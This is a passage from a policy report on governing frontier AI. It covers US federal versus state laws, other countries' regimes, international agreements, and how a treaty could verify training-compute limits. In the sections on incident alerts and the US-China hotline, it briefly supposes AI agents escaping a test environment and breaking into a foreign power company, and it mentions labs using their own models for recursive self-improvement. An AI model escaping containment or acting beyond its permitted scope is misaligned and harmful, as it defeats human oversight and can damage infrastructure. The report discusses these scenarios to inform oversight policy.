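| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Keep laws weaker than the federal one | Not yet published |
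| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | States could adopt stronger protections | Not yet published |

A federal floor can be hard to apply. Suppose federal law requires a report within 72 hours whenever a developer loses control of a model, and a state requires one within 24 hours but only if somebody is hurt. The state's deadline is stricter, but its rule covers fewer incidents. A court that compared the laws line by line would keep the 24-hour deadline, but one that compared them as a whole might strike down the state's law. Congress could avoid most of this problem by overriding a state rule only when a developer can't obey both it and the federal rule.

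### One rule or fifty

The best argument for a national rule is that the federal government is better equipped than the states to regulate AI. Bullock points out that Illinois's audit law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, so auditors paid by the companies they check may compete to be the most lenient. The Commerce Department regularly writes complicated regulations, and the June draft would have given its testing center $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. Only the federal government can use classified knowledge of weapons or negotiate with China. Bullock also doubts that a New York financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal agency could.

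Industry groups emphasize the cost of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption of state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions.

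The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which don't concern frontier models. If all 50 states passed their own frontier disclosure laws, and each cost Alder, the hypothetical large developer, $815,500 a year, the highest available estimate, the total would be about $41 million, or 0.2 percent of its revenue. Developers would have a stronger complaint if state laws contradicted each other, but so far the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a developer can comply with all of them at once.

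States have moved faster than Congress. CSIS calls them "laboratories of democracy", and the description fits how disclosure rules spread. California tried them first, New York and Illinois copied most of them, Illinois added audits, and federal drafters took some of California's wording almost unchanged. A federal law that barred stricter state rules would end these experiments just as governments are starting to learn what works. It would also leave nobody to act if a president chose not to enforce it. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for federal testing and reporting rules that would not preempt state law, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

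The laboratory comparison has a weakness, though, because a state's experiment can affect people outside the state. California's law affects models that people use in every state, and people in other states didn't elect its legislature. The Supreme Court tolerates this to some extent. In 2023 it upheld another California pork law, even though most of the farms affected were in other states, mainly because the law treated Californian and out-of-state producers alike.

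Federal minimum standards that states could exceed, with a single report that every state accepted, would meet most of the objections on both sides. Developers would avoid filing the same information many times, and a state that saw a new danger could act without waiting for Congress. One large state could still impose a stricter rule on companies, but that seems an acceptable drawback given how long Congress has taken to pass anything.

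### How other countries regulate advanced models

Even a perfect American law would apply only to companies that do business in the United States. Those include most of the leading developers, but Chinese developers are only months behind, and anyone can download the models they publish. Four countries outside the EU and the United States show how much national approaches differ.

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies also test a model on questions sampled from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern forbidden political content. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-made text, images and sound. An official safety framework, revised that month, discusses people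 losing control of AI, but it is only guidance. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover a lab that built AGI and kept it in-house.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they do it. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. Like the EU's act, it treats sensitive uses such as hiring and medicine separately, but it uses the American compute threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is roughly what Alder would earn in half a minute. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

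Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that contains no fines. It set up a national AI headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give advice or guidance. The country's AI Safety Institute publishes voluntary testing guides for developers. This approach depends on companies caring about their standing with the government, so it may work better on Japanese firms than on American ones that serve Japan from abroad.

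The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Each regulator applies existing law in its own field, so the medicines regulator handles medical AI and the data protection regulator handles personal data. For frontier models, the government relies on the AI Security Institute, which tests them with the companies' consent. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not published a bill.

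Of these four, only South Korea ties legal safety duties to a training threshold, and its penalties are tiny. None of the four could do much about a dangerous model from abroad except block access to it.

### How European rules spread

The EU has more influence abroad than those countries because companies want to sell to its 450 million people. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". It is strongest when making separate products for Europe and everywhere else would cost more than following the European rule everywhere. In 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, Apple switched the iPhone to a USB-C charging port in every country.

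Some AI rules fit this pattern well. A company trains a model once and sells the same weights around the world. If it tests the model for bioweapons risk to satisfy the AI Office, American users benefit too. If it then retrains the model to fix a flaw, it has little reason to keep selling the flawed version in Brazil. Rules about the product built on the model are easier to confine to Europe. A developer can show a label or turn on a filter only for European users, or hold the product back from Europe, as Apple has with its new Siri on the iPhone.

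The effect is also weak for models that companies use only internally, because a company that never sells a model in Europe has little to fear from losing European customers. If the first AGI is an internal tool for building better AI, market access will give the EU little influence over it when influence would matter most. Companies can also resist when they do offer models in Europe. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, although the AI Act still applies to its models there.

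Other legislatures can also copy a law, regardless of what companies do. Ziosi and colleagues argue that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. So far, foreign legislators have borrowed from both California and the EU and kept penalties low.

### What governments have agreed so far

Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, which isn't yet in force, international efforts have produced advice and promises. The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write an annual report on AI's risks and benefits but aren't allowed to tell governments what policies to adopt. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss the findings. Its meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117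 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and its officials have rejected any central international control of AI.

On November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't compel them to, and General Assembly resolutions on subjects like this don't bind states. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

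Smaller groups can move faster. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The United States and China have the most advanced developers, so their absence limits the agreement. The alerts could still be useful, because a company that knows how another's model escaped can check its own test environment for the same flaw.

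During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a separate arrangement between those two governments, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Its most obvious use is to prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a call from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating. The American government would first have to know about the break-in, which is another reason to require developers to report incidents quickly.

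A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline doesn't commit either country to any safety measure, but it is the only AI arrangement on this list that includes both countries and directly concerns the dangers of advanced models.

Amodei wants talks with Beijing alongside export controls on chips. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks stricter controls would strengthen the United States' position if it ever wanted a treaty. They might, but they also give China a reason to hide how many chips it has, and the parties to any treaty on training would need to know that number.

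### What a treaty would have to verify

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 10^26 operations to train a model until inspectors had checked its safety. Each would worry that the other was cheating, since a secret model could give a country an enormous advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program for years after joining it.

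Advanced AI chips are a good place to start because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the machines that print the finest circuits, and most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, but China is building up its own production and would have to open its factories too.

Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, has been accused of helping to get restricted chips to China, and that American officials added it to a trade blacklist on November 23. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500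 kilometers of the server. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but not who is using it. Until the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16, Chinese developers could legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centers.

Small errors in counting chips would matter. If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four months.

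Satellites can find the largest data centers, whose cooling equipment and power lines are hard to hide. They would struggle to find the 10,000 missing chips, which would need only about 14 megawatts with cooling, no more than many ordinary data centers use. Satellite images also can't show whether a building full of chips is training a new model or answering customers' questions. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,700 next year, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit.

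Inspectors would need another way to check the training run itself. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would later repeat a few randomly chosen parts to see whether the fingerprints matched. A developer that had trained a different model, or used more computation than it declared, would probably get caught. The method requires chips that neither side can tamper with and a computer that both sides trust, and nobody has yet built such a system for rival governments. Developers would also have to risk exposing their most valuable secrets to inspectors.

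| What the treaty must check | Possible today? |
|---|---|
| How many advanced chips factories make | Mostly, if governments give access to the factories |
| Where the chips are | Roughly, for chips that support location checks |
| Where the largest data centers are | Yes, from satellites and power use |
| What a data center is computing | Not without people or trusted equipment inside |
| Whether a declared training run is honest | Only in research proposals |
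| Whether a lab uses its model to build the next one | Not without inspectors inside the lab |
| Whether someone has copied the weights | No |

The items that matter most for recursive self-improvement are near the bottom of the table. To limit how companies use their own models, an international body would need something like the embedded evaluators that Amodei recommends. China and the United States are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors to their labs before they have tried something less intrusive.

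Nuclear diplomacy suggests that an international AI agreement could begin with rules that governments can verify. By 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had argued for years about a complete ban on nuclear tests, mainly because the Soviets wouldn't accept enough inspections to rule out secret underground explosions. The three governments then dropped underground tests from the talks and agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself. A similar AI agreement would require governments to declare their largest data centers and report dangerous incidents, and would postpone limits on training until inspectors could check them.
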